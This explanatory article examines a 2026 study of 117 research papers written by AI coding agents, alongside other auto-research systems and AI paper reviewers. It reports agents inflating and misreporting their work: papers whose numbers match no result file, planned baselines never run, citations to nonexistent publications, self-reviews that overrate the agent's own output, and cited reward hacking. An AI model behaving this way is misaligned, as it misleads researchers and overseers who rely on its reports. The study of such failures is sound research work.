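# "How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?": the study of 117 AI-written papers and what it shows

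## What is auto-research, and what did the paper set out to measure?

In auto-research, an AI system carries out a whole research project itself, from the idea through the experiments to the written paper. It has gone furthest in computer science, where an experiment is usually a program and the system needs no laboratory. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhengxin Zhang, Ning Wang, Sainyam Galhotra and Claire Cardie of Cornell University examined how good the resulting papers are. They posted the study on 18 May 2026 and a revised version on 13 October. None of the 117 papers that three commercial AI systems wrote for them reached the acceptance bar of a leading conference. The main weakness was the experiments, which were often too small to support the paper's claims or did not match what the paper reported.

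The systems studied are agents, which are language models that work in steps and use tools such as a command line, a code editor and web search. An agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The instructions and software that organise its work are called a scaffold. They set which stage comes next, which files the agent must hand in and when it should stop. Besides the paper, the agent produces code, logs, result files and plans. These are the project's artifacts, and they matter here because nobody can tell from a manuscript alone whether an experiment ran.

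A typical machine learning paper proposes a method and has to show that it helps. This requires a baseline (an existing method to compare it with) and usually ablations (tests that remove one component to see whether it matters). Suppose an agent adds two new components to an image classifier and accuracy rises by two points. If the baseline was weak, the rise may be meaningless, and without ablations, readers can't tell whether one component produced all of it. Zhang and colleagues instructed their agents to include at least two baselines, one simple and one strong or recent, and to plan an ablation for every new component before running anything.

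Computer scientists publish their most important work at conferences. Several reviewers read and score each submission, and a senior reviewer, the area chair, weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. Leading conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme with lower standards for acceptance. The best-known success of auto-research came at a workshop.

### The AI Scientist

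Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the AI Scientist with university researchers. In the first version, described in *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a language model started from a template, a small working program that trained a standard model within minutes. The system proposed ideas for changing the template, rated them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and dropped those too close to papers it found in an online database. A coding assistant then edited the template and ran the experiments, revising the plan after each result for up to five rounds. Finally, the system filled in a blank conference paper section by section. Each paper cost less than $15 to produce.

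According to Lu and colleagues, some of these papers would have met the acceptance threshold of a top conference. They based this on an automated reviewer they had built from the language model GPT-4o and tested on 500 real submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning venue. Its balanced accuracy was 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on accepted and rejected papers, so guessing yields 50%. The automated reviewer was more lenient than people, accepting 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the comparable figure for human reviewers was 17%.

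*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), the second version of the system, was the first to have its papers reviewed by humans. It wrote its code from scratch instead of starting from a template. It tried many variants in parallel, set aside those that crashed for debugging, and developed the most promising ones through four stages: a prototype, tuning, the main experiments and the ablations. The organisers of an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results agreed to include three of its manuscripts among the 43 submissions. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which. One manuscript scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as promised. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

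So an AI system could write a paper, with no human editing of the text or code, that persuaded human reviewers at a real venue. The result is much weaker evidence of how often it could do so, because people had picked three ideas out of about forty, run the system several times on each, and chosen the best manuscript from each set. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted at least one paper to pass review and were not estimating a success rate. The workshop also had a low bar, accepting 70% of submissions, as *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out, while the main conference accepted 32%. At the workshop's rate, about two of three ordinary submissions would be accepted. Only one of the three AI papers was, which is hardly evidence of above-average work, though three papers are too few to be strong evidence of anything. The team's own researchers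 judged that none of the three belonged at the main conference.

Yamada and colleagues also read the code of the successful paper, which had tested whether a certain penalty during training helps a network recombine familiar parts in new ways and reported that it does not. They found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%, which means much of the test used examples the network had already seen. An overlap like this is easy to miss when reading only the manuscript, and the workshop reviewers had objected to other things: a thin motivation, a single type of network, and artificial data.

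The journal version of the project, published in *Nature* in March 2026, added the finding that newer underlying language models produced higher-scoring papers. Lu and colleagues took this as a strong sign that future versions of the system would be much more capable. However, the scores again came from an automated reviewer, and the article lists faulty implementations, shallow methods and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures.

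### Karpathy's loop

The word "autoresearch" became widely known in March 2026 through a much narrower program. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), code that lets an agent improve the training of a small language model overnight. By his description, the agent may edit one file, which holds the model and the training procedure. It must not change a second file, which prepares the data and computes the score. The score is the model's error in predicting text outside its training data, measured in bits per byte, so lower is better. Each experiment trains for exactly five minutes. The agent keeps its change if the score improves, undoes it otherwise, and then tries something else. It runs about twelve experiments an hour.

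The method works. VentureBeat reported that 126 experiments in one night lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent ran about 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Critics considered this little more than AutoML, an older family of techniques that automatically search for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that those techniques were far weaker than his agent, which could write arbitrary code, learn from its previous experiments and look things up on the internet.

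Either way, the loop needs a clear score that can be computed quickly, and a research paper has no such score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, attributes the loop's success to having a single, unambiguous number as its score. Karpathy similarly recommended the approach for any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. No five-minute test can show whether an idea is new, whether the comparison was fair, or whether anybody should care about the answer. In Karpathy's setting, a person chooses the question, the data and the measure before the agent starts, and the agent doesn't have to write a paper. His loop automates the experimental stage of the research cycle, while full auto-research has to automate the other stages too.

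### Degrees of autonomy

The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) describes such differences on a five-level scale, based on who directs, carries out and checks the work.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, human only | Nothing beyond ordinary digital tools | Everything that takes scientific judgment |
| L1, human-led, AI-assisted | Searches, summarises, brainstorms, drafts | Lead the project and make all important decisions |
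| L2, human-verified, AI-executed | Writes and runs code, analyses data, sometimes produces a whole paper | Set the agenda and check whether the results hold |
| L3, AI-led, human-assisted | Plans, runs and validates most of the project, and drops weak directions | Supervise and step in when something goes wrong |
| L4, AI-autonomous | Completes research end to end, including the checking | Provide institutional oversight and later audits |

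The survey places both versions of the AI Scientist at L2, even though the system went from idea to manuscript without a human edit. L3 requires output that is scientifically credible without routine human checking, and no current system has clearly met that standard. L4 is an upper bound.

The survey also finds that high autonomy is most plausible in fields such as computing, where the products of research are machine-readable and quick to verify, and least plausible where claims depend on physical experiments or on ethical and institutional judgment. An agent that cannot produce sound research in computer science is therefore unlikely to do better in a wet laboratory.

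### What Zhang and colleagues set out to measure

Earlier systems had already shown that AI can produce a complete paper. Sakana AI titled the first stage of its own history of the project "Proving It's Possible". Zhang and colleagues start by observing that being able to produce a paper doesn't make the paper good, and that the field had not systematically studied how good agents' papers are.

The study's design differs from the AI Scientist's in several ways. It used three commercial coding agents as sold: Claude Code (running the language model Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5). Each ran in a thin scaffold called ResearchArena, which takes an agent through ideation, experiments, writing and review with light guidance. Keeping the scaffold thin makes it easier to attribute a paper's merits and faults to the agent rather than to the scaffold. Each agent made three attempts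 in each of 13 fields of computer science, which gives 3 × 13 × 3 = 117 papers. The study counts all of them, so it can report a success rate, whereas Yamada and colleagues had picked the best manuscripts and left the success rate to future work. It also keeps each paper with its artifacts, so that a reviewer can compare the text with the code and logs.

Kang and Xiong (2024) had already used the name *ResearchArena* for an unrelated benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. That benchmark tests whether language models can find, rank and organise the literature for a survey article, and involves no experiments or finished papers.

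Zhang and colleagues never formally define "true auto-research". They base their conclusion that there is "still a long way to go" on whether a top venue would accept the papers. Under their guideline, reviewers give each paper an overall score from 0 to 10, in even numbers only, on a scale modelled on ICLR's. The threshold is 8, which means a clear accept. A 6 sends the paper back for revision, and anything lower is a rejection.

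This test has merit because a paper has to be new, sound and of interest to other researchers all at once, so fluent prose should not be enough. Under the guideline, novelty is the most important criterion, and reviewers must run at least five online searches before they score it. Human researchers face the same standard, and the builders of AI systems did not invent it for their own products. However, Zhang and colleagues applied it themselves, through AI reviewers and their own reading, so their verdict is an estimate of what a conference would decide.

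Missing ICLR's acceptance bar does not by itself show that an agent is worse than human researchers, since the conference rejected about two thirds of its submissions in 2025. But at that acceptance rate, about 37 of 117 ordinary submissions would be accepted, while the authors estimate that none of the agents' papers would be. Acceptance also depends on the reviewers. In an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, another leading conference, two committees judged the same submissions, and according to figures cited by Lu and colleagues, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. This inconsistency matters for papers near the threshold and much less for those far below it.

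A more serious gap is that acceptance does not guarantee honest results. Reviewers mostly work from the manuscript, where invented numbers can look as good as real ones. Zhang and colleagues also audit the artifacts, which in effect makes their standard stricter than a conference's. In other respects the test is too narrow. It counts only papers, so it gives no credit for an 11% faster training run, which is worth having whether or not anyone could publish it. One accepted paper also does not show autonomy in the survey's sense, because a system at L4 would have to carry a line of research from one project to the next and abandon the directions that fail, while an agent in ResearchArena writes one paper at a time.

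## How did the agents produce 117 papers?

Every paper began with a seed, the name of a research field such as "Computer Vision" or "Operating System Design". From that, the agent had to find its own question, data and method. Zhang and colleagues gave each of the 13 seeds three times to each of three agents, Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Kimi Code (the Chinese company Moonshot AI), so each agent wrote 39 of the 117 papers.

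The agents had only ordinary processors (CPUs) for five of the seeds: causal learning, compiler optimisation, data integration and cleaning, operating system design, and probabilistic methods. For the other eight, they also had a GPU, the kind of chip researchers use to train neural networks. Those seeds were AI for biology, computer vision, datasets and benchmarks, generative models, interpretability, natural language processing, privacy in machine learning, and supervised representation learning. The agents wrote 45 papers on the CPU seeds and 72 on the GPU seeds. Each run had four CPUs and 60 GB of memory. The GPU was a single Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of its own memory, which is enough to train small models and run medium-sized existing ones.

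Repeating each seed three times helps to show whether a good or bad paper was luck, but an agent's attempts at the same seed can overlap. Claude Code's second and third papers on compiler optimisation both propose a method named ShapleyPass, which uses a formula from game theory to measure how much each optimisation step contributes. Two of its three papers on supervised representation learning adjust the training according to which classes the model confuses. The 117 papers therefore contain fewer than 117 independent ideas, and any comparison of two agents within one field uses only three papers from each.

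### From a seed to a plan

ResearchArena gives the agent a written guideline at each stage. The guidelines come in six versions with the same structure, one each for machine learning, systems, databases, programming languages, theory and security. The details below are from the machine learning version.

In the ideation stage, the agent must search the literature before it proposes anything, starting with the last six months and working back to the classic papers. It looks for gaps, such as limitations that recent authors admit or problems on which simple methods still do surprisingly well. Once it has an idea, it must check whether the idea already exists, including under other names, because neighbouring fields often use different words for the same thing. If the idea exists and leaves no room for improvement, the agent starts over.

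The agent produces three outputs at this stage. The file `proposal.md` is a full research proposal with an introduction, the approach, related work, planned experiments and references. A shorter file, `idea.json`, states the hypothesis and the results that would confirm or refute it. The agent also saves a folder of the key papers it found, so that reviewers can check that the papers exist.

Next, the agent turns the proposal into `plan.json`, a list of steps with specific datasets, measures and settings. It must define in advance which experimental results would disprove its claim. For example, it can claim that removing a component lowers accuracy on two specific datasets, but not just that its method is promising. The agent must include at least two baselines and tune them as carefully as its own method. It may use the test data only once, for the final evaluation, since choosing settings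 by their test score would inflate the result.

The agent also has to estimate whether the plan fits its time limit. With N independent experiments and K GPUs, the total is roughly N/K times the length of one experiment. In the guideline's example, five baselines, the new method and three ablations make nine experiments of 30 minutes each. With eight GPUs, eight experiments run at once and the ninth runs afterwards, so the work takes one hour of the eight-hour budget. That leaves plenty of time for analysis and figures.

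In the main study, however, the agents had one GPU at most. Running the same nine experiments one after another takes 4.5 hours, which still fits. But researchers usually repeat each experiment, because chance in training can give two runs of the same program different scores. Running each experiment three times makes 27 runs, which would take two hours on eight GPUs and 13.5 hours on one. An agent can save some time by running several small models on the GPU at once. Otherwise it has to shrink the plan, and the guideline suggests fewer repetitions, smaller models or fewer datasets. Zhang and colleagues later judged many of the experiments too small on these grounds.

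The instructions on repetition are also unclear. Programs generate random values from a starting number, confusingly also called a seed, and researchers repeat an experiment with different seeds. Under the planning rules, the agent must use "a fixed random seed", but under the reviewers' guideline, reviewers check whether the results come from several. Other passages suggest that repetition is expected, such as the sample results file, which contains a standard deviation that makes no sense for a single run. Still, an agent that followed the planning rule literally would run everything once and lose marks for it.

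### From a plan to a paper

The agent then writes the code and runs it. Each experiment has its own folder inside `exp/`, containing the program, its settings, the logs and a `results.json` file with the scores. This layout lets a reviewer trace a number in the paper back to the program that produced it. The agent must carry out every step of the plan, even if it looks slow. If a step cannot run, for instance because the GPU runs out of memory, the agent must explain why in a `SKIPPED.md` file in that step's folder.

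If the results contradict the hypothesis, the agent has to report this honestly. The guideline describes well-analysed negative results as valuable, and several papers state a negative result in the title. For example, Claude Code wrote a paper on "Spectral Token Gating", a technique meant to make image models more robust, and labelled the paper "A Negative Result".

In the writing stage, the agent produces `paper.tex`, a manuscript in the format of a leading machine learning conference. It works from its proposal, writing the methods and experiments first and the abstract last. Every number must match the results in `exp/` exactly, and every reference must be a real publication that the agent looked up before citing. A typical paper should have 15 to 30 references. According to the project page of Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code's papers averaged 15.1, while Codex's and Kimi Code's averaged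 fewer than 15, at 12.8 and 10.5. The finished paper then goes to AI reviewers, some of which also see the code and logs.

Zhang and colleagues describe their guidance as light, which is fair in that the agent picks the topic, designs the experiments and writes all the code. But the instructions are long and specific, and the agents broke them in many of the papers, with numbers that match no result file, planned baselines that were never run and references to publications that don't exist. The agents had explicit rules against all of these failures, so a vague assignment can't explain them.

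### Self-refinement

After each stage (ideation, experiments and writing), the agent reviews and scores its own work. If the score is below a threshold, the agent revises the work and scores it again, for up to three rounds. The table shows how often the score rose, stayed the same or fell in these rounds, and the average change in points.

| Stage | Agent | Average change | Rose | Fell | Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
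| Idea | Claude Code | +2.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Idea | Codex | +0.4 | 35% | 15% | 51% |
| Idea | Kimi Code | +3.0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Experiments | Claude Code | +2.2 | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Experiments | Codex | +2.0 | 78% | 2% | 20% |
| Experiments | Kimi Code | +2.2 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| Paper | Claude Code | 0.0 | 43% | 23% | 34% |
| Paper | Codex | +1.5 | 64% | 7% | 29% |
| Paper | Kimi Code | +1.6 | 61% | 5% | 34% |

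Every revision of an idea raised its score with Claude Code and Kimi Code, by an average of 2.1 points for Claude Code and 3.0 for Kimi Code. Codex raised its ideas by only 0.4 points, and half of its revisions made no difference. Scores for experiments rose by about 2 points with all three agents. When Codex and Kimi Code revised their papers, scores rose by about 1.5 points and improved in more than 60% of the rounds, while Claude Code's average change was zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that revising the paper tends to leave the score unchanged or lower, but this is true only of Claude Code.

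Each agent scored its own work, so a higher score need not mean better work. Part of the rise may also be a statistical effect. Scores vary somewhat from one reading to the next, and the agents revised only work that scored below the threshold. Some of that work had scored low by chance, and its second score would tend to be higher even if the agent had changed nothing. Rescoring the unrevised drafts, or showing both versions to an outside reviewer, would separate real improvement from this effect. Kimi Code gave its revised ideas the largest gains, yet every AI reviewer in the study gave Kimi Code's finished papers the lowest average score. Those papers might have been even worse without the revisions.

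Language models have a measurable bias towards their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models grade answers against yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a certain test. When an answer failed a criterion, a model could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the answer was its own. Not every model showed this bias, but some did even though the criteria were objective. Most of the qualities that make a good research idea are harder to check.

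The problem can persist over many rounds of work. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly edit web pages where people sign up for a service, while a simulator that the agent couldn't access counted the sign-ups. The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed flat or fell in 56% of them. When a stronger model read all the files with instructions to be critical, 44% of the changes it accepted still made things worse. The same model made no false acceptances on another task, where the files themselves showed whether the work had succeeded. This was a small pilot with a single agent, so the percentages may not carry over to research. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) had already found a similar divergence between a model evaluator's scores and human judgement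 as a model revised its own work.

If Park and Choi are right about the cause, self-review should be good at checking numbers but poor at judging ideas. An agent can open `results.json` to check whether a table matches it, but nothing in its workspace shows whether other researchers will find the idea interesting. Even the number check was unreliable in practice, as papers with mismatched numbers passed self-review.

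### Time and programming language

Claude Code took 13.0 hours per paper on average, Codex 6.8 and Kimi Code 4.1. (The project page gives 13.7 hours for Claude Code and 6.9 for Codex.) All 117 papers together took about 930 hours, less than many researchers spend on a single conference paper. Experiments took 67–83% of the time, depending on the agent, and self-refinement only 3–8%. Some Claude Code runs lasted more than 40 hours because the agent kept returning to the experiments after reviewing its own work. The 3–8% therefore probably covers only the reviewing, with the repeated experiments counted as experiment time.

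The agents wrote nearly all their code in Python. On the project page, Zhang and colleagues put its share at 96.6% for Claude Code, 100% for Codex and 99.2% for Kimi Code, and they note that the agents used it even for operating systems, where researchers usually work in other languages. The core of an operating system is mostly written in C, and a Python program can simulate it but can't easily run inside it. One of Codex's papers on operating systems, for example, is a "Simulator-Backed Trace Study". The choice matters less for compilers, because a short Python script can run a real compiler many times with different settings.

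Language models tended to choose Python before these agents existed. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight older models to start projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly. Python was still the leading choice in 58% of cases, and no model used Rust, a language designed for fast, safe programs. ResearchArena also steered its agents towards Python. The experiment stage calls for self-contained Python code, the sample folders contain files named `run.py`, and the reviewers' guideline includes an instruction to look for Python files. At least some of the agents' near-total use of Python therefore comes from the scaffold, so it is weak evidence of what they would have chosen by themselves.

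## How good do the papers look to a reviewer that reads only the manuscript?

The best of the agents' papers look competitive to a reviewer that sees only the text. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer (SAR), an AI system that reads a manuscript and scores it on the ICLR scale, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR 2025. However, SAR scored accepted ICLR papers only slightly higher than rejected ones, so similar scores are weak evidence of similar quality.

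### How SAR works

SAR is a free website for researchers who want quick comments on a draft. In *Tech Overview*, Jiang and Ng trace the idea to a student whose paper had been rejected six times in three years, with about six months between rounds of comments.

SAR receives the paper's PDF but not the code or the logs. It converts the PDF into text and searches the web for papers on arXiv, where most AI researchers post their work, that address the same problem, use related techniques or provide relevant benchmarks. For the most relevant results, it uses either the abstract or a summary that it writes from the full text. A language model then uses this material to review the paper, following a template.

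SAR rates a paper on seven points: originality, the importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity, value to other researchers, and how well the paper's relation to earlier work is explained. It then multiplies each rating by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. Jiang and Ng used linear regression to find the weights that best reproduced the human scores of 150 submissions to ICLR 2025. They then tested SAR on 147 other submissions from the same year.

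In that test, the rank correlation between SAR's score and one human reviewer's score was 0.42, and between two human reviewers it was 0.41. A rank correlation measures how similarly two reviewers order the same papers. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.42 means SAR and a human reviewer would agree on which of two random papers is better only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

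Jiang and Ng take this as a sign that SAR is approaching human-level performance. This is true in a narrow sense, since SAR agrees with a human reviewer about as often as a second human would. But a single reviewer is a noisy judge, which is why conferences use several. Correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low, since adding two points to every score would leave it unchanged. And the test used only submissions to one machine learning conference, so it doesn't show how SAR handles papers written by agents, or papers on compilers and operating systems. Jiang and Ng expect SAR to be less accurate in fields that post less of their recent research on arXiv.

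### The scores

Zhang and colleagues ran SAR on all 117 papers. For comparison, they added 200 human-written papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected, and 102 papers by FARS, an auto-research system from the company Analemma. The standard errors in the table are calculated from their figures.

| Papers | Number | Average SAR score | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
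| ICLR 2025, accepted | 100 | 5.59 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Claude Code | 39 | 5.45 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| ICLR 2025, weighted average | 200 | 5.42 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| ICLR 2025, rejected | 100 | 5.34 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| FARS | 102 | 5.06 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Codex | 39 | 4.93 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Kimi Code | 39 | 4.24 | 0.84 | 0.13 |

ICLR had accepted half of the 200 human papers but only about 32% of all submissions. The weighted average corrects for this difference. With mean scores of 5.59 for accepted papers and 5.34 for rejected ones, the average submission would score 0.32 × 5.59 + 0.68 × 5.34 = 5.42.

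Claude Code's average score lies between those of the rejected and the accepted human papers, but it is imprecise. With a standard deviation of 0.70 across 39 papers, the standard error is 0.70/√39, or about 0.11, so the true average is probably between 5.23 and 5.67, within two standard errors of the measured one. The averages of both human groups fall inside that range. SAR's scores therefore can't distinguish Claude Code's papers from accepted papers, rejected papers or the average human submission.

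Claude Code's lead of 0.39 over FARS is clearer, at about three times its standard error, and Kimi Code is well behind the others. Codex and FARS are too close to rank.

Zhang and colleagues also count the papers that scored 6 or more, which they treat as SAR's acceptance threshold. Claude Code had eight (21%), Codex four (10%), FARS one and Kimi Code none. The threshold is a poor measure of acceptance, because the papers that ICLR accepted averaged 5.59, and many of them would miss it too.

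### FARS

FARS has a much heavier scaffold than ResearchArena. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe separate agents for ideation, planning, experiments and writing, which pass files to each other through a shared workspace. The scaffold assigns experiments one at a time. For each, one agent plans how to carry it out, another checks the plan against the original proposal, and the scaffold verifies that the output is complete. Before writing starts, an agent links every planned claim to the experiment that supports it.

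In its first public run, FARS wrote 166 papers in 417 hours. It started from nine AI topics, such as continual learning and world models, but was allowed to explore others, and 94 of the papers are on other topics. Analemma published all the papers, including weak ones and negative results. Each paper is short by design and tests a single hypothesis.

Tang and colleagues also used SAR to compare FARS with six other systems. FARS averaged 5.00, ahead of DeepScientist at 4.13 and ScientistOne at 4.00. The first AI Scientist averaged 2.29 over 71 papers, and three papers by its successor averaged 2.40. The ranking is rough because the systems worked on different topics and some released only a few papers.

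Claude Code scored higher still with a thin scaffold, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that complex auto-research frameworks are unnecessary. The scores don't establish this. SAR learned its weights from full-length conference papers, which may put the short FARS papers at a disadvantage, and the two systems use different language models as well as different scaffolds. Running the same model in both scaffolds would be a fairer test.

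### Was ResearchArena 100 times cheaper?

Zhang and colleagues estimate that their 117 papers cost about $1,000 in total, or $9 each, while FARS cost $104,000, or $1,040 per paper. They describe their approach as roughly 100 times cheaper. Their project page gives a different total for FARS, $186,000. Tang and colleagues report the same $186,000 for all 166 papers, which is about $1,120 each, so the cost per paper hardly changes. (The project page shows the $186,000 next to a count of 102 papers, and dividing one by the other would wrongly give about $1,820.)

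The estimate for ResearchArena is more doubtful. It appears to rest on subscriptions, which the project page lists at $200 for Claude Code, $200 for Codex and $100 for Kimi Code. These add up to $500, half the total in the paper, perhaps because the work took more than one month. A subscription has a flat price up to a usage limit, so heavy users can pay much less than they would if charged per token (the unit of text providers use to measure usage). The $9 estimate also seems to leave out hardware, while the total for FARS includes both its GPU cluster and its 21.6 billion tokens.

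Correcting for this narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the 72 papers on GPU seeds took as long as the average paper, they used about 570 GPU-hours. At an assumed $1 per hour, that adds about $5 to the average cost of a paper. If the tokens were worth ten times the subscription price, each paper would cost about $90, still only a twelfth of the FARS figure.

Much of the remaining difference is in how much computing each system had. FARS had a cluster of 160 GPUs for 417 hours, or up to 400 GPU-hours per paper, while an agent in ResearchArena had one GPU for between 4 and 13 hours on average. SAR did not rate FARS's manuscripts higher, despite the extra computing and engineering behind them.

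### Can SAR tell good papers from bad ones?

Accepted human papers scored 0.25 points more than rejected ones under SAR. ICLR's reviewers had given the same papers averages of 6.54 and 5.02, a gap of 1.52. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that SAR is a much weaker judge than human reviewers and should not be used alone.

SAR's gap between accepted and rejected papers is 2.6 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, but it is too small to be much help in judging a single paper. The averages and standard deviations imply that a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one about 60% of the time. In their own test, Jiang and Ng found 75% for SAR and 84% for the score of one human reviewer. With samples of this size, chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 75% to 60%. SAR may have changed between the two tests.

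The regression accounts for part of the small gap. When the seven ratings only partly predict human scores, the regression reduces its error by predicting scores close to the average, so SAR's scores bunch together. This helps explain why none of the 117 papers scored above 6.3. But bunching doesn't change the order of the papers, so it can't explain why SAR so often scores a rejected paper above an accepted one.

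Using acceptance decisions to compare SAR with human reviewers favors the humans, because ICLR bases those decisions largely on the human scores. A paper that happens to get generous reviewers is more likely to be accepted, and its high score then looks like a good prediction. Jiang and Ng raise this problem with their own comparison. A fair test would need a second group of human reviewers with no influence on the decision.

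In the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, two committees judged the same papers, and Tang and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.58 between the committees' average scores. If ICLR's reviewers are about as consistent, a second group of reviewers would score the accepted papers roughly 0.9 points higher on average than the rejected ones (0.58 × 1.52). So a good part of the human advantage is built in, but the rest is still more than three times SAR's gap.

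Data from ICLR 2026 show a similar pattern. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,015 papers that each had at least one official review by a person and at least one that detection software had labelled as AI-generated. The people deciding which papers to accept could see both kinds of review. A random accepted paper had a higher average human score than a random rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. Reviewers who submitted AI-generated text may still have chosen the scores themselves, so the comparison is imperfect.

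SAR also gives a recommendation in words, which doesn't always match its score. Zhang and colleagues found some papers with scores above 6 that it did not recommend, and some with scores around 4.5 that it did recommend. So they read every review and labelled it as an acceptance or a rejection. They counted "borderline accept" and "conditional accept" as acceptances, and relied on the review's tone when it gave no clear recommendation.

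By these labels, SAR accepted 76% of the accepted human papers and 52% of the rejected ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 62%, close to the 65% that Lu and colleagues reported for the AI Scientist's reviewer. With ICLR's actual mix of accepted and rejected papers, SAR would accept about 60% of submissions, almost twice the conference's own rate.

The acceptance rates for the AI papers were 41% for Claude Code, 22% for FARS, 13% for Codex and 5% for Kimi Code. These verdicts put the agents further behind human researchers than the scores do. Claude Code's 41% (16 of 39 papers) is far below the 76% for accepted human papers, but the difference from the 52% for rejected ones could be chance. Zhang and colleagues treat the verdicts as evidence of a large hidden gap. That may be right, but the verdicts come from the same reviewer they consider unreliable, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention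 hiding from the labellers which papers agents had written.

### Does SAR overrate papers written by AI?

The most direct evidence comes from FARS, whose papers were scored by both SAR and people. Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers with reviewing experience, mostly PhD students, who wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers. The papers averaged 3.23 from these reviewers and 5.00 from SAR. No reviewer gave any paper an 8 or a 10, and of the 95 papers with two or more reviews, only two averaged 6. SAR and human reviewers differ much less on human-written papers from ICLR 2025, with weighted averages of 5.42 and 5.50 respectively. On average, SAR's scores are about right for human-written papers but much too high for FARS papers.

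Errors by SAR do not explain all of the 1.8-point difference. The volunteers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they could inspect the code and logs. They also used ICLR's 2026 scale, on which the low scores are 0, 2 and 4, while SAR was trained on the 2025 scale, on which they are 1, 3 and 5. Comparing scores on the 2026 scale avoids this mismatch. Baumann and colleagues report an average score from human reviewers of 4.3 for a sample of 60 human submissions to ICLR 2026. People scored the FARS papers about 1.1 points below the typical submission, and SAR scored them only about 0.4 points below.

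SAR scores papers generously partly because it misses many errors, even when they are visible in the text. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 177 errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and checked which ones each AI reviewer found. SAR found 40.7%. It caught about half of the numerical, mathematical and general errors, but only 9% of the errors in what the paper said about other publications. The language model GPT-5.5, with a single sentence of instructions, found 60.5%. SAR may do better on short machine learning papers, because astrophysics is outside its main field and it reads only the first 15 pages of a paper. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), who built a rival reviewer, measured the precision of SAR's criticisms, roughly the share that are valid, at 59.8% on a benchmark of 78 papers.

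An invented result that is consistent throughout a paper is even harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues observed that SAR checks whether the claims in one part of a paper agree with the numbers in another, but almost never checks whether the experimental results are valid. The reviewers with access to the code and logs gave every agent a lower average score than SAR did. They were also better at finding related work and gave lower scores for novelty. SAR does detect thin experiments, and experimental design was its most common criticism of all three agents' papers.

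They also found that SAR treats negative results as a sign of honesty and rewards them. The scores give this only limited support. Claude Code's three papers with "Negative Result" in the title averaged 5.97, half a point above its overall average, but Codex's five papers with "Negative" in the title averaged 4.94, almost exactly its overall average.

The evidence better supports a related claim, that SAR tolerates very small studies if the papers state their size openly. Codex's "DriftAnswer-Py", whose title calls it a "12-Item Executable Pilot", scored 6.3, the joint highest of all 117 papers. Its "RevisionBench", whose subtitle calls it a case study of a "Failed-Construction", scored 6.2. A human reviewer might also appreciate the honesty, but would probably consider twelve test items too few for a new benchmark.

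### Agents4Science and other AI reviewers

Other AI reviewers have similar problems, and their scores depend heavily on the underlying model. The clearest example is Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 where AI systems were the first authors and the first reviewers. Its organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, had three language models score 253 papers from 1 to 6, and they report the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). All three had the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned on ICLR papers to make the scores follow human ones. The average score was 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

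The models' scores correlated at 0.48 on average, so their rankings of the papers matched about as closely as human reviewers' rankings do. The models differed mainly in how high they scored papers overall, so a paper's score could change by almost two points on a five-point range depending on which model reviewed it.

Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with an average AI score of at least 4, without seeing the AI reviews. GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Some disagreement was likely because the organisers had selected these papers for their high AI scores. But Gemini's reviews could be far too flattering. One called a paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the favourable ones.

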